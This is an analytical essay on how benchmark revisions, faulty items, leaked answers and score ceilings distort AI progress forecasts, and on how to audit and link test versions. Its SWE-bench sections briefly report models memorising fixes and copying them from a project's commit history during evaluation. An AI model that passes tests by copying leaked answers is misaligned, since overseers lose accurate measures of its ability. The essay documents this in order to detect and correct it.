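The first bracket compares one model on two tests, so any difference in scores comes entirely from the change of test. The second compares two models on one test, so it measures how much the models improved, at least on the new version's questions.

The first bracket can have several causes, and a tester can separate them by changing one thing at a time. Suppose an old benchmark has 1,000 items and the old model solves 800. The designers drop 400 items, including 392 that the old model solved. They add 200 hard items, and it solves 40 of them. They also rewrite 100 items whose answers had leaked into training data, and the old model now solves 66 of those instead of 90. Finally, they let models run code.

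| Change to the test | Old model's score | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | |
| Drop 400 mostly solved items | 68% | −12 points |
| Add 200 harder items | 56% | −12 points |
| Rewrite 100 leaked items | 53% | −3 points |
| Let models run code | 62% | +9 points |

If a new model scores 74% on the finished version, the best published score falls from 80% to 74%, even though the new model beats the old one by 12 points on that version.

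The order of the steps changes each step's effect but not the total. Running code would probably have added less than 9 points on the original 1,000 items, because the old model already solved most of them.

The effect of leaked answers is the hardest to isolate, because rewriting an item can also make it more difficult. Researchers can check for this by giving the original and rewritten items to a model trained before the answers were published. If that model scores 1 point lower on the rewritten items and the newer model scores 3 points lower, leakage accounts for about 2 points of the newer model's drop.

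A small overall change in scores can also result from large effects that mostly cancel out. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, revised its test of factual knowledge, AA-Omniscience, in October 2026. It cut the test from 6,000 questions to 3,000, removing saturated and published questions, adding new ones and correcting faulty ones. Scores fell by only 2 points on average. Removing saturated questions should lower scores and correcting faulty ones should raise them, so each effect could have been larger than 2 points.

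### Humanity's Last Exam and the 50% forecast

The first scores on Humanity's Last Exam were low by design. GPT-4o scored 3.3% and o1 scored 9.1% on the first release, which had about 3,000 questions. The same models scored 2.7% and 8.0% on the final 2,500, so the difference comes from the questions. According to Scale AI's leaderboard page for *Humanity's Last Exam*, the organisers had removed errors that the public reported and questions that were easy to find online, and had filled some of the gaps from a backup pool.

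In the paper on *Humanity's Last Exam*, the organisers wrote that models could plausibly exceed 50% by the end of 2025. Whether they did depends on the test conditions:

- In November 2025, Google reported 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro without tools.
- With web search and the ability to run code, the same model scored 45.8%.
- In July 2025, xAI reported 50.7% for Grok 4 Heavy, which runs several agents in parallel. It used tools and answered only the questions without images.

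The best of these scores was about 12 points short of the forecast under the conditions of the organisers' first tests, which allowed no tools. "Plausibly" isn't a probability, so we can infer little from the miss about the organisers' judgement. But it does show why a forecast should specify which tools are allowed and which set of questions is used.

In March 2026, a Neuroscience News article on *Humanity's Last Exam* reported that the most advanced models had difficulty exceeding 50%. By late November, the top score on Scale AI's leaderboard was 54.8%, and the second-highest was 46.5%.

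Progress looks much slower in the second year than in the first. The odds of a correct answer rose 6.9-fold as the score went from o1's 8.0% to Gemini 3 Pro's 37.5%, but only doubled as it went from 37.5% to 54.8%. Another 6.9-fold increase in the odds would have taken the score to about 80%.

Filtering accounts for part of the first gain, because o1 was one of the models used to filter the questions. Artificial Analysis discourages comparing those models directly with others for this reason. If we start instead from o3-mini, which wasn't a filtering model and scored 13.4%, the odds multiplied by 3.9. A second gain of the same size would have brought the score to 70%, still 15 points above the actual result. These figures are approximate because the 13.4% covers only text questions. Faulty questions may explain some of the remaining slowdown, since they limit how high a score can go. According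 to the leaderboard page, leading models are expected to reach a "noise ceiling".

### HLE-Diamond

HLE-Diamond is a revised version of HLE with 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score at 68%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 64% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 60%, according to Artificial Analysis.

A chart that joined this result to the older leaderboard would show the best score rising from about 55% to 68%. Cleaning the questions could by itself produce a jump that large. If a share $f$ of the old questions were faulty and the model failed all of them, removing them would raise its score from $s$ to $s/(1-f)$. A rise from 54.8% to 68% would require $f$ to be about 19%. But the designers may also have changed the average difficulty of the remaining questions, and the two scores come from different testers. Measuring how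 much of the jump came from cleaning would require running the same model on both sets under the same conditions.

Artificial Analysis's older evaluation used only the 2,158 text-only questions, but 272 of the 1,000 HLE-Diamond questions include an image. A model that can't take images receives only the text of those 272 questions, and they still count towards its score. It can therefore lose up to 27 points because of missing images, which couldn't happen in the older series.

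The even split between reasoning and knowledge questions also affects the size of Opus 5.5's lead over Astra. Both models score 78% on the reasoning questions, but on the knowledge questions Opus scores 58% and Astra 50%. If four fifths of the questions tested reasoning, Opus's overall lead would shrink from 4 points to less than 2.

The organisers also maintain HLE-Rolling, a version they update with corrections from the community. They replaced some of its easy questions with harder ones from a private set, which should lower scores. Two revisions of the same exam can therefore shift a model's score in opposite directions.

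### BIG-Bench Hard and its successor

Suzgun and colleagues built BIG-Bench Hard in 2022 from tasks on which earlier language models scored below the average human rater. When they showed OpenAI's Codex examples of problems worked out step by step, instead of asking for the answer straight away, its score rose from 56.6% to 73.9%, passing the human average of 67.7%. The questions and the model were the same, so the 17-point gain came from the prompt.

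The gain was probably larger than it would have been on the full set of more than 200 tasks. The earlier models had been asked to answer straight away, so the filter would have tended to keep tasks where that worked badly. A filter can keep tasks that models fail because of how they are used, as well as tasks they lack the ability to do. Scores on the first kind can jump as soon as someone finds a better way to use the models.

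By 2025 the best models scored above 90% on BIG-Bench Hard, and Google researchers replaced each of its 23 tasks with a harder one. They revised each new task until two Gemini models both scored below 70% on it. The best model tested on the new version, BIG-Bench Extra Hard, was o3-mini, which averaged 54.2%. The best model that wasn't specialised for reasoning averaged 23.9%.

The headline figures were lower still, at 44.8% and 9.8%, because the researchers changed how they averaged the tasks. They used a harmonic mean, which gives most weight to a model's worst results. If $a_i$ is the percentage score on task $i$, then

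$$H = \frac{23}{\sum_{i=1}^{23} \frac{1}{a_i + 1}}$$

The choice of average changes how DeepSeek R1 ranks against Gemini 2.0 Flash. R1's plain average over the 23 tasks is 35%, compared with 24% for Flash. But R1 scored zero on two tasks, so its harmonic mean is 6.8%, below Flash's 9.8%. Without those two tasks, R1's harmonic mean would be about 15%. At least one of the zeros may be partly due to limited output length, since the researchers found that most scores below chance came from models that reached their output limit without giving a usable answer.

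Random guessing also scores lower on the new tasks, at about 8%. It scored at least 22% overall on the old ones, because eight of them had two possible answers and five more had at most five. This difference explains little of the fall for strong models, since a model that scored 90% on the old tasks would lose only about 2 points from it.

Most of the fall from above 90% to 54% therefore seems to come from harder tasks. The new inputs are about six times as long, and Gemini 2.0 Flash writes answers about seven times as long. The researchers also blocked some shortcuts. When they lengthened the logic expressions, a reference model still solved them by writing a line of Python, so they replaced some of the "True" and "False" terms with factual sentences that the model had to judge for itself.

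The new version reuses no tasks from the old one, and it also tests some new skills, such as finding errors in someone else's reasoning. Even a model's scores on both versions therefore can't show how much harder the new tasks are when they test the same skill.

### From SWE-bench Verified to SWE-bench Pro

GPT-5 scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified on its release in August 2025. A month later, Scale AI published SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, and GPT-5 scored 23.3% on its public tasks. Because the model was the same, the entire 52-point drop belongs in the first bracket of the formula.

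Some of the drop came from how the agent was run. OpenAI had measured the 74.9% with its own setup, while Scale AI used one scaffold for all models and limited how long they could work. Scale AI's leaderboard later listed GPT-5 at about 42% on the same tasks under looser limits, which recovers 18 or 19 of the 52 points.

Leaked answers account for another part. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for some tasks in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. One of them required an edit_only parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it had memorized the parameter from a later version of Django.

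Those 31 tasks are worth 6 points on a 500-task benchmark. The full benefit of leakage could be larger, because knowing the fix also helps on tasks that are possible without it, and that benefit probably grew as scores rose. OpenAI's reviewers judged that serious faults made 82 of the tasks extremely difficult or impossible. The leading model in September 2026 scored 97%, which means it failed only 15 tasks. Unless the faults had been fixed, it must have passed at least 67 of those 82, and memory is the most likely explanation for many of those passes.

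OpenAI found fewer and milder leaks in SWE-bench Pro, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word. Scale AI tested models on private code from startups, where GPT-5 scored 14.9%, 8 points lower than on the public tasks. Leakage may explain part of the difference, but the private projects may also be harder.

Harder tasks probably explain most of the rest of the drop. SWE-bench Pro leaves out very small edits, and its reference solutions change about 107 lines across four files on average, whereas many SWE-bench Verified tasks are quick fixes. So the drop from 75% to 23% is poor evidence that the earlier score came mostly from memorisation.

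Leakage and faulty tests also affect how fast scores rise on the old version. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026, and OpenAI asked whether the remaining failures came from the models or the dataset. The slowdown was weak evidence of a plateau in coding ability, because the test could no longer measure that ability well.

### A physics test without its easiest questions

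CritPt consists of 70 research-level physics problems. When it came out in September 2025, GPT-5 scored only about 10% even with coding tools. A second version corrected errors and unclear wording. For version 5 of its Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis removed the 30 problems that seven frontier models had each solved in all five attempts. GPT-6 Astra still scored 72% on the remaining 40.

The score is high because a problem was removed only if models had solved it in all 35 of 35 attempts. If each model had a 95% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, the problem would still have an 83% chance of staying in the test. The hard subset therefore probably includes many problems that leading models solve nearly every time.

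For any of the seven models, the score on all 70 problems follows directly from the score $x$ on the hard subset:

$$\text{full score} = \frac{30 + 40x}{70}$$

If Astra solves the removed problems as reliably as the seven did, its 72% corresponds to 84% on the full set. Claude Opus 5.5's 61% would correspond to 78%. Removing the 30 problems widens their gap from about 6 points to 11, even though the difference comes from the same problems in both cases.

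Removing the 30 problems multiplies every score gap among the seven filtering models by 1.75 and leaves their order unchanged, which is much less harmful than building a test from one model's failures. Comparisons with other models are less reliable, because a weaker model may fail some of the removed problems and the hard subset doesn't count those failures.

The corrected questions account for some of the rise from about 10% to the equivalent of 84% in just over a year, but probably not most of it. They could explain most of it only if the majority of the original problems had been unsolvable as written. The grading also changed in November 2026, when Artificial Analysis regraded every model using improvements from CritPt's creators, so scores published in October may not match later ones.

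### How far behind are open-weight models?

Open-weight models are those whose trained parameters anyone can download. In version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index, the best one was 3 points behind the leader. In version 5, released in October 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, a gap of 12. (Kimi's weights were still awaiting release. Among models whose weights were already available, the best scored 32.)

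If the same two models set the gap in both versions, all 9 points of the widening come from the change of test, because the models didn't change. The published scores show where in version 5 the gap arises:

| Test | Weight in the index | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Points of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.8 |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 |
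| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 46% | 28% or less | at least 2.7 |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.6 |
| The other five tests | 50% | | | about 1 or less |

The four named tests are new or revised in version 5. They make up half the index and account for about 11 of the 12 points. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test that stayed in the index, Kimi scores highest of all.

Version 5 also seems to spread scores out more in general. Users can choose how much effort a model puts into a question, and the difference between GPT-6.1 Sol's scores at its lowest and highest settings doubled from 10 points to 20. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, it grew from 20 points to 29. Stretching the old 3-point gap between models by the same proportions gives only 4 to 6 points. The other 6 to 8 points of the new gap seem to come from what the new tests measure, but this estimate is rough because differences between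 effort settings and between models may not stretch equally.

A likely explanation is that Kimi is weaker at scientific work and specialist knowledge, and that the old mix of tests gave those weaknesses less weight or was too easy to reveal them. Another is that open-weight models may have done well on the old version by training on public questions, an advantage that would shrink now that private questions or answers make up 60% of the index. This is less likely because the two tests with the widest gaps, HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, are both public.

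So the 12-point gap can be accurate for these models and still be no evidence that open-weight models fell further behind in October. Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index alongside version 5 for comparisons over time. A forecaster who has only the Intelligence Index should compare both groups of models within one version.

### MATH, a jump without a new version

MATH, published in 2021, is a set of 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions. It counts as a sampled benchmark here because its designers didn't select problems by whether models failed them. The best model at the time scored 6.9%.

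That summer, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best score in June 2022. Their central estimate was 12.7%, but Google's Minerva scored 50.3% just before the deadline. The forecasters had not expected scores to reach about 50% until 2025.

The benchmark's questions hadn't changed, so the new result can't be due to easier items or a filter. Google's tests on its own models show where most of the gain came from:

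| Model and method | Score on MATH |
|---|---|
| Best model in 2021 | 6.9% |
| PaLM, Google's general language model | 8.8% |
| Minerva, which is PaLM with further training on mathematical and scientific text | 33.6% |
| Minerva, taking the most common of 64 answers | 50.3% |

The further training added about 25 points and the voting about 17. Even without the voting, the score would have been more than twice the forecast.

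The forecasters were extrapolating from scores near zero, which indicate little about how close models are to solving many of a benchmark's items. Filtered benchmarks start near zero by design, so forecasters face this problem on nearly every new one. A sampled benchmark can also start near zero if its tasks are hard enough for current models.

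## Separating model failures from faulty questions

A model can fail an item because the item is faulty. In one problem from SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic problems, you have 14 bags of cookies and are asked how many bags of cookies you have. The answer key gives 2, so a model that correctly answers 14 gets no credit. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) gives this example from a re-check of fifteen older benchmarks.

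Filtering raises the proportion of faulty items. Suppose that 2% of the 1,000 items in the invented pool from earlier have a wrong answer key. The old model is marked wrong on those 20 items whenever it answers correctly, so they stay in the benchmark however many tries it gets, while most of the sound items are removed.

| Filter | Sound items left | Wrongly keyed items left | Share wrongly keyed |
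|---|---|---|---|
| None | 980 | 20 | 2% |
| Failed once | about 270 | 20 | 7% |
| Failed five times | about 85 | 20 | 19% |

If a share $f$ of the pool is faulty and a share $r$ of the sound items survives the filter, then

$$\text{faulty share after filtering} = \frac{f}{f + (1-f)\,r}$$

A stronger filtering model lowers $r$, which raises the faulty share. About 19% of the questions attempted for Humanity's Last Exam passed the model filter. If 15% of the published questions are faulty, as few as about 3% of the attempted questions could have been faulty, assuming human reviewers later removed sound and faulty questions at similar rates.

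The calculation assumes that models fail every faulty item, which is too pessimistic. Vendrow and colleagues found faults in 30 of 300 SVAMP questions, but removing or correcting those questions reduced the average model's errors by only 14.5. So models gave the expected answer to about half of the faulty questions, probably because they could guess what the writer meant. Faults can also make an item easier to pass. If its marking is so lenient that wrong answers are accepted, a filter tends to remove it.

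*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* reports that the AFLite filter kept a disproportionate share of items on which annotators had disagreed. The labels on these items aren't necessarily wrong, but a model's score on them partly measures how often the model agrees with the majority of annotators.

### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, used human review and AI analysis to check the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It judged about 29% of the answers wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's organisers then ran their own checks. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, reviewed all 2,500 questions for *HLE-Verified*.

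| Auditor | Questions covered | What counted as a fault | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Biology and chemistry | Answer wrong or misleading, given published research | about 29% |
| Organisers | Samples from the public set, all subjects | Experts disagreed with the answer | 15.4% |
| Organisers | Biology, chemistry and health | Experts disagreed with the answer | about 18% |
| Organisers | Biology, chemistry and health | At least one expert disagreed | 25% |
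| Zhai and colleagues | All subjects | Question or answer needed a change | about 26% of text-only questions |

*Humanity's Last Exam* estimates that 15.4% of questions are faulty across the whole exam and 18% in a few subjects. The 18% should be compared with FutureHouse's 29%, because both cover only those subjects. Much of the dispute seems to be about how many experts have to object to a question for it to count as faulty. If one is enough, the organisers' figure is within 4 points of FutureHouse's.

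The last row is calculated from published scores. Zhai and colleagues accepted 668 questions as they stood, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many of the revisions changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores, so 1,143 is not a count of wrong answers. GPT-5.2's score rose by 38 points on the text-only questions whose wording or answer had changed, and by 10 points on the text-only exam as a whole. If its score on the unchanged questions stayed the same, the changed ones make up about 26% of the text-only exam. Scores for most other models give almost the same share.

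That 26% could be too high, because it includes repairs to notation that may not have misled anyone, or too low, because it leaves out any faults among the uncertain questions. Some of the repairs are also debatable. One question is about speculative decoding, in which a draft model proposes text and a target model accepts or rejects it. The task is to give the acceptance rate when both are the same model. The original answer was less than 1, because hardware introduces small numerical differences. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is right in theory, though the question's writer may have been asking about practice.

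All seven models in Zhai and colleagues' results table scored higher on the repaired questions than on the revised exam as a whole. Grok 4.1 answered 43% of the repaired questions correctly and 29% overall. One possible explanation is that many of these questions had passed the original filter because they were faulty, not because they were hard. Another is that the repair process may have shifted the new answer key towards what models tend to say, since Zhai and colleagues used models' answers to flag errors and suggest repairs, although experts made the final decisions.

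### Sampled benchmarks have the same problem later

As models improve, faulty items make up a growing share of their failures on a sampled benchmark, even though nobody filters its items on model failures. The same formula applies, with $r$ now the share of sound items that the model fails. If 2% of the items are faulty and the model always fails those, they account for 17% of its failures when it solves 90% of the sound items, 40% when it solves 97%, and 67% when it solves 99%.

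Faulty questions cause most of the remaining failures on some old benchmarks and very few on others. Vendrow and colleagues inspected every item that at least one of several leading models failed. They call the corrected sets "platinum benchmarks", meaning that a score of 100% should be possible. Faulty items caused 91% of the average model's errors on HotpotQA, a reading test, and 48% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They caused only 5% on MMLU's high-school mathematics questions, so nearly all of those failures were the models' own mistakes. These shares could be slightly too low, because the method misses any faulty item on which every model agrees with the key.

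Two audits of SWE-bench Verified disagree. In one, from June 2025, Brand and Denain found 85 tasks that none of the top five submissions had solved. They judged 14 of the 40 they examined to be invalid, which implies that about 6% of the whole benchmark is invalid. Assuming the same rate among tasks that only one or two submissions had solved raised the estimate to 10%.

In February 2026, OpenAI reported on the 138 tasks (27.6% of the benchmark) that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team re-checked any fault they flagged. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or 16% of the benchmark:

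- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests demanded details that the description didn't ask for. One set of tests imported a function called get_annotation, so a working fix that used another name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One description covered a single bug, while its tests covered three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between 35% (14 of 40) and 59%, since 14 faults in 40 tasks suggest a true rate between about 22% and 50%. If anything, the first audit should have found the higher rate, because a task that five systems all fail is more likely to be faulty than one that a single model sometimes fails. The six engineers in the second audit probably noticed faults that the smaller team in the first missed. Neither audit covered the tasks that models usually solved, so the 16% is a minimum.

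### SWE-bench Pro and lenient tests

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The next day, a post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, described a Claude-assisted audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks. It reported that the most common fault was lenient tests. For example, one task was to let users register without an email address, but none of its tests covered that case. Another task's tests came from a buggy version of the project, so a correct solution would fail.

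OpenAI later audited the 731 public tasks itself and withdrew its recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic screen flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated each one, and a researcher made the final judgement and found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 as broken (34.1%). In one broken task, the description asked for one space but the hidden test expected two, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

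The engineers and the agents disagreed most about lenient tests, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. Lenient tests are easy to miss because the model passes and nothing looks wrong. The LessWrong audit probably found so many because it sampled tasks at random instead of starting from suspicious ones.

A model can score above 70% on a benchmark with 30% of its tasks broken, because lenient tests raise scores while strict ones lower them. The best score on SWE-bench Pro had already reached 80.3%, with only 144 failures. Even if the leading model passed every task with lenient tests, it must also have passed at least 26 of the other broken tasks by the agents' count, or 36 by the engineers'.

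### Leaked answers

A model can pass a broken task by correctly guessing an unstated requirement, by having seen the answer in training, or by finding the answer during the test.

Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026 because some models had copied fixes from the project's commit history, the record of changes stored with the code. After another test replaced it, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder. Codex had scored only 31 on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests. Copying by other models may explain part of the change in ranking, but the new test may also suit Codex better.

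Testers can prevent a model from looking up a task's fix. When Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified, it blocks network access and deletes all project history later than the issue. That doesn't help if the model memorised the fix in training. To check for this, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, while another model judged how much they revealed. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, reproduced details of the description and the fix, including line numbers. This is good evidence that the model had seen the task, but it doesn't show how much the exposure raised its score.

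An unusually high score is another warning sign. OpenAI's engineers judged 16% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified to be close to impossible, but the leading models score 97%, which is too high if the engineers are right. Leaked answers are the most likely explanation, but the engineers may have been too strict, or models may have become very good at guessing hidden requirements. A forecaster can test for leakage by comparing these scores with scores on similar tasks written after the models' training data ends.

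### What a ceiling does to a trend

Let $a$ be a model's success rate on sound items and $q$ its chance of getting credit on a faulty one. Its expected score is

$$s = (1-f)\,a + f\,q$$

and a perfect model, with $a = 1$, would score $1 - f(1-q)$. That is the ceiling. If models never pass faulty items, the ceiling is simply $1-f$.

Suppose that 16% of the questions on a test are impossible, and that the odds of solving a sound question quadruple every year.

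| | Start | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on sound items | 50% | 80% | 94% | 98% |
| Published score | 42% | 67% | 79% | 83% |

The published score appears to level off, and its odds multiply by 2.8, then 1.8, then 1.3. A forecaster who fitted those odds would conclude that progress was slowing, even though its rate hadn't changed. Dividing the score $s$ by its distance from the ceiling $c$, $s/(c-s)$, recovers the true odds if models always fail the faulty items.

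The same correction doesn't explain the slowdown on Humanity's Last Exam. Using the estimate that 26% of questions are faulty, the ceiling is 74%, or a few points higher if models sometimes match a wrong answer key. Without the correction, the odds of a correct answer rose 3.9-fold from o3-mini to Gemini 3 Pro, then 2.1-fold from Gemini 3 Pro to 55.5%, the top score that Artificial Analysis listed in August 2026. With the correction, the odds rose 4.6-fold and then 2.9-fold. The second rise is still much smaller, and 55.5% is well below the ceiling.

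Score ceilings matter most for forecasts of when a model will reach a given score. If 16% of a benchmark's questions are impossible, a model can't legitimately score above 84%, so a forecast of when it will score 90% depends on when the answers will leak or someone will repair the test.

### Auditing a sample of failures

A forecaster can estimate a ceiling without checking every item:

1. Run several strong models from different companies, a few times each, on a fixed version of the benchmark. Block access to the answers.
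2. Sort the items into those that every model failed, those that some failed, and those that all passed. Draw a random sample from each group, with most of the effort going to the failures.
3. Write down what counts as a fault before looking at any items. For a ceiling, the test is whether a competent answer to the question as written would lose credit.
4. Have at least two specialists attempt each sampled item before they see the key or the models' answers. Then show them both and ask for a verdict of sound, faulty or unsettled.
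5. Record separately any items that give credit for wrong answers. These inflate scores but don't lower the ceiling.
6. Multiply each group's fault rate by its share of the benchmark, and add up the results.

Models' answers can help specialists decide which questions to check for errors. Vendrow and colleagues expected models to agree on a different answer when the answer key is wrong, and to disagree with one another when a question is badly written. But agreement among models doesn't prove that the key is wrong, because models also make some of the same mistakes.

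If group $g$ makes up a share $W_g$ of the benchmark, and $x_g$ of the $n_g$ items sampled from it are faulty, then with $p_g = x_g/n_g$ the estimate and its standard error are

$$\hat f = \sum_g W_g\,p_g \qquad\qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{\sum_g W_g^2\,\frac{p_g(1-p_g)}{n_g}}$$

Suppose that, of a benchmark's 1,000 items, all models failed 200, some but not all models failed 300, and all models passed 500. Specialists check a sample from each group for faults that would cause a correct answer to be marked wrong. They find such faults in 24 of 60 items from the first group, 4 of 40 from the second and none of 40 from the third. The estimated share of faulty items is 0.2 × 40% + 0.3 × 10% = 11%, with a standard error of about 2 points. This puts the ceiling on scores at about 89%, and probably between 85% and 93%.

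If the specialists couldn't settle another 6 of the 60 items in the first group, counting those as faulty would lower the estimate to 87%. A forecaster should report both figures and repeat the audit whenever someone repairs the benchmark or changes how it is marked.

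## Joining benchmark versions into one series

Few benchmarks stay useful long enough to support a long forecast, so forecasters often want to continue a series on the next version. This requires linking, or placing scores from both versions on one scale. The crudest way is to run one model on both versions and add the difference between its scores to every later score on the new version. If the model scores 80% on the old version and 50% on the new one, the correction is 30 points. But a later model that scores 75% on the new version would have a linked score of 105%, so the correction can't be 30 points for every model.

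### What a link needs

A better method takes several models that have run on both versions and fits a line:

$$g(\text{new}) = a + b\,g(\text{old})$$

The function $g$ puts the scores on a suitable scale. For percentages, $g$ is usually the logit (the logarithm of the odds), and for time horizons it is the logarithm of the length.

If $b = 1$, the new version shifts every model's score by the same amount $a$ on that scale, so the distances between models and the measured rate of progress stay the same. Suppose the new version divides every model's odds by 4. Two models that scored 80% and 90% on the old version then score 50% and 69% on the new one. The gap grows from 10 points to 19, but the stronger model's odds are still 2.25 times the weaker model's.

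If $b$ is above 1, the same models' scores are further apart on the new version, so progress looks faster on it. A forecaster who only shifts the old scores by a constant will then see an acceleration where the two versions join, even if the pace of progress never changed.

With a single common model, a forecaster can estimate $a$ only by assuming that $b$ is 1. Two models give both numbers but no idea of the error. With more models, the standard error of the slope is

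$$\text{SE}(b) = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}}$$

where $x_i$ is model $i$'s old score on the chosen scale and $\sigma$ is the typical scatter around the line. Doubling the spread of the old scores halves the error, which would otherwise take about four times as many models. It is therefore worth running an outdated, weak model on the new version, as long as it doesn't score close to zero there.

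Models used to filter a new benchmark version make bad common models (the models scored on both versions to link them), because their scores on the new version are too low. Suppose four models score 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% on the old version, and their fair scores on the new one would be 12%, 27%, 50% and 73%. A line fitted to the new scores against the old ones on the logit scale then has a slope of 1. If the designers filtered the new version against the strongest model, and that model scores 50% instead of 73%, the slope drops to 0.7.

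Versions can also share items instead of models. Scores on unchanged items are comparable across versions, so those items can connect two groups of models that never took the same full test. The shared items need to range from easy to hard, which they won't if the designers carried over only the hardest ones. They also need to stay out of training data, or newer models' scores on them will be inflated.

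### Costa's audit

Costa set out to forecast AI milestones but concluded that the public record could not support such forecasts without strong extra assumptions. The resulting audit, which covers evidence up to August 2026, includes two tests of linking benchmark versions. One compares METR's Time Horizon 1.0 with its revision, 1.1, on seven models, and the other compares MMLU with MMLU-Pro on six.

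| Link | Scale | Slope $b$ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time Horizon 1.0 to 1.1 | Logarithm | 1.206 | 1.021 to 1.390 |
| MMLU to MMLU-Pro | Logit | 0.976 | 0.793 to 1.159 |
| MMLU to MMLU-Pro | Probit (similar to logit, based on the normal curve) | 1.043 | |
| MMLU to MMLU-Pro | Percentage points | 1.312 | |
| MMLU to MMLU-Pro | Logarithm | 1.984 | |

By the first slope, if one model's time horizon is twice another's on version 1.0, it is about 2.3 times as long on version 1.1. A doubling time of seven months on the old version would become 5.8 months on the new one, with a range of 5.0 to 6.9 months over the slope's interval. The slope stays above 1 whichever model is left out, ranging from 1.126 to 1.275. The true slope may be steeper, because Costa's method treats the old measurements as exact, and errors in them usually bias a fitted slope towards zero.

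The relationship between MMLU and MMLU-Pro scores depends on the choice of scale. On the logit scale, changing tests looks like shifting every score by a constant, but in percentage points, a 10-point gain on MMLU corresponds to a 13-point gain on MMLU-Pro. Costa points out that logit and probit suit scores with a floor and a ceiling, though this doesn't make either one correct. MMLU-Pro also requires more reasoning and offers more answer options, so the link between the two tests reflects changes in both difficulty and what is measured.

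A slope of 0.976 is weak evidence that the true slope is 1. With so few models, the true slope for either link would have to differ from 1 by at least about 25% to give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 shared models for the METR link and 23 for the MMLU link, assuming the same scatter and spread of scores. If the scores were spread twice as widely, about ten models would be enough for the METR link.

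Missing overlap is a wider problem in Costa's data, where only seven of the 62 models have both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. All 35 open-weight models have a compute estimate, but none has a time horizon. METR also produced 73% of the quantitative results, so agreement among them is not independent confirmation. Costa chose these models for the analysis, so the percentages may not hold for AI models in general.

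One of Costa's proposals is to test a fixed panel of open-weight models repeatedly. Such models would make good anchors because anyone can keep a copy and run it on each new version of the benchmark, whereas a company can withdraw a closed model.

### Linking dozens of benchmarks at once

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the statistical method that Ho and colleagues developed for combining benchmarks. Each model $m$ has a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$:

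$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

This is the item response formula from earlier, applied to whole benchmarks with a slope added. Ho and colleagues fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two benchmarks can be joined without a model in common if other models and benchmarks form a chain between them.

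Converting the scores to logits and eliminating $C_m$ gives the earlier straight-line link, with

$$b = \frac{\alpha_{\text{new}}}{\alpha_{\text{old}}} \qquad\qquad a = \alpha_{\text{new}}(D_{\text{old}} - D_{\text{new}})$$

So the index assumes that a straight line on the logit scale links every pair of benchmarks.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. They have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, and about 13 on ARC-AGI. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, that rise would take two and a half years on WeirdML and 11 months on ARC-AGI.

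The scores don't determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore gave WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The current index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. It also uses a Bayesian fit, which gives a 90% interval for every other model's position relative to those two.

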